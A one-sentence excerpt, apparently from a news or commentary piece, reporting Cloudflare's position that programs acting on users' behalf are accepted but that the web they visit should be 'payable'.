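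Cloudflare accepts that such programs act for their users, but still wants the web they visit to be "payable".
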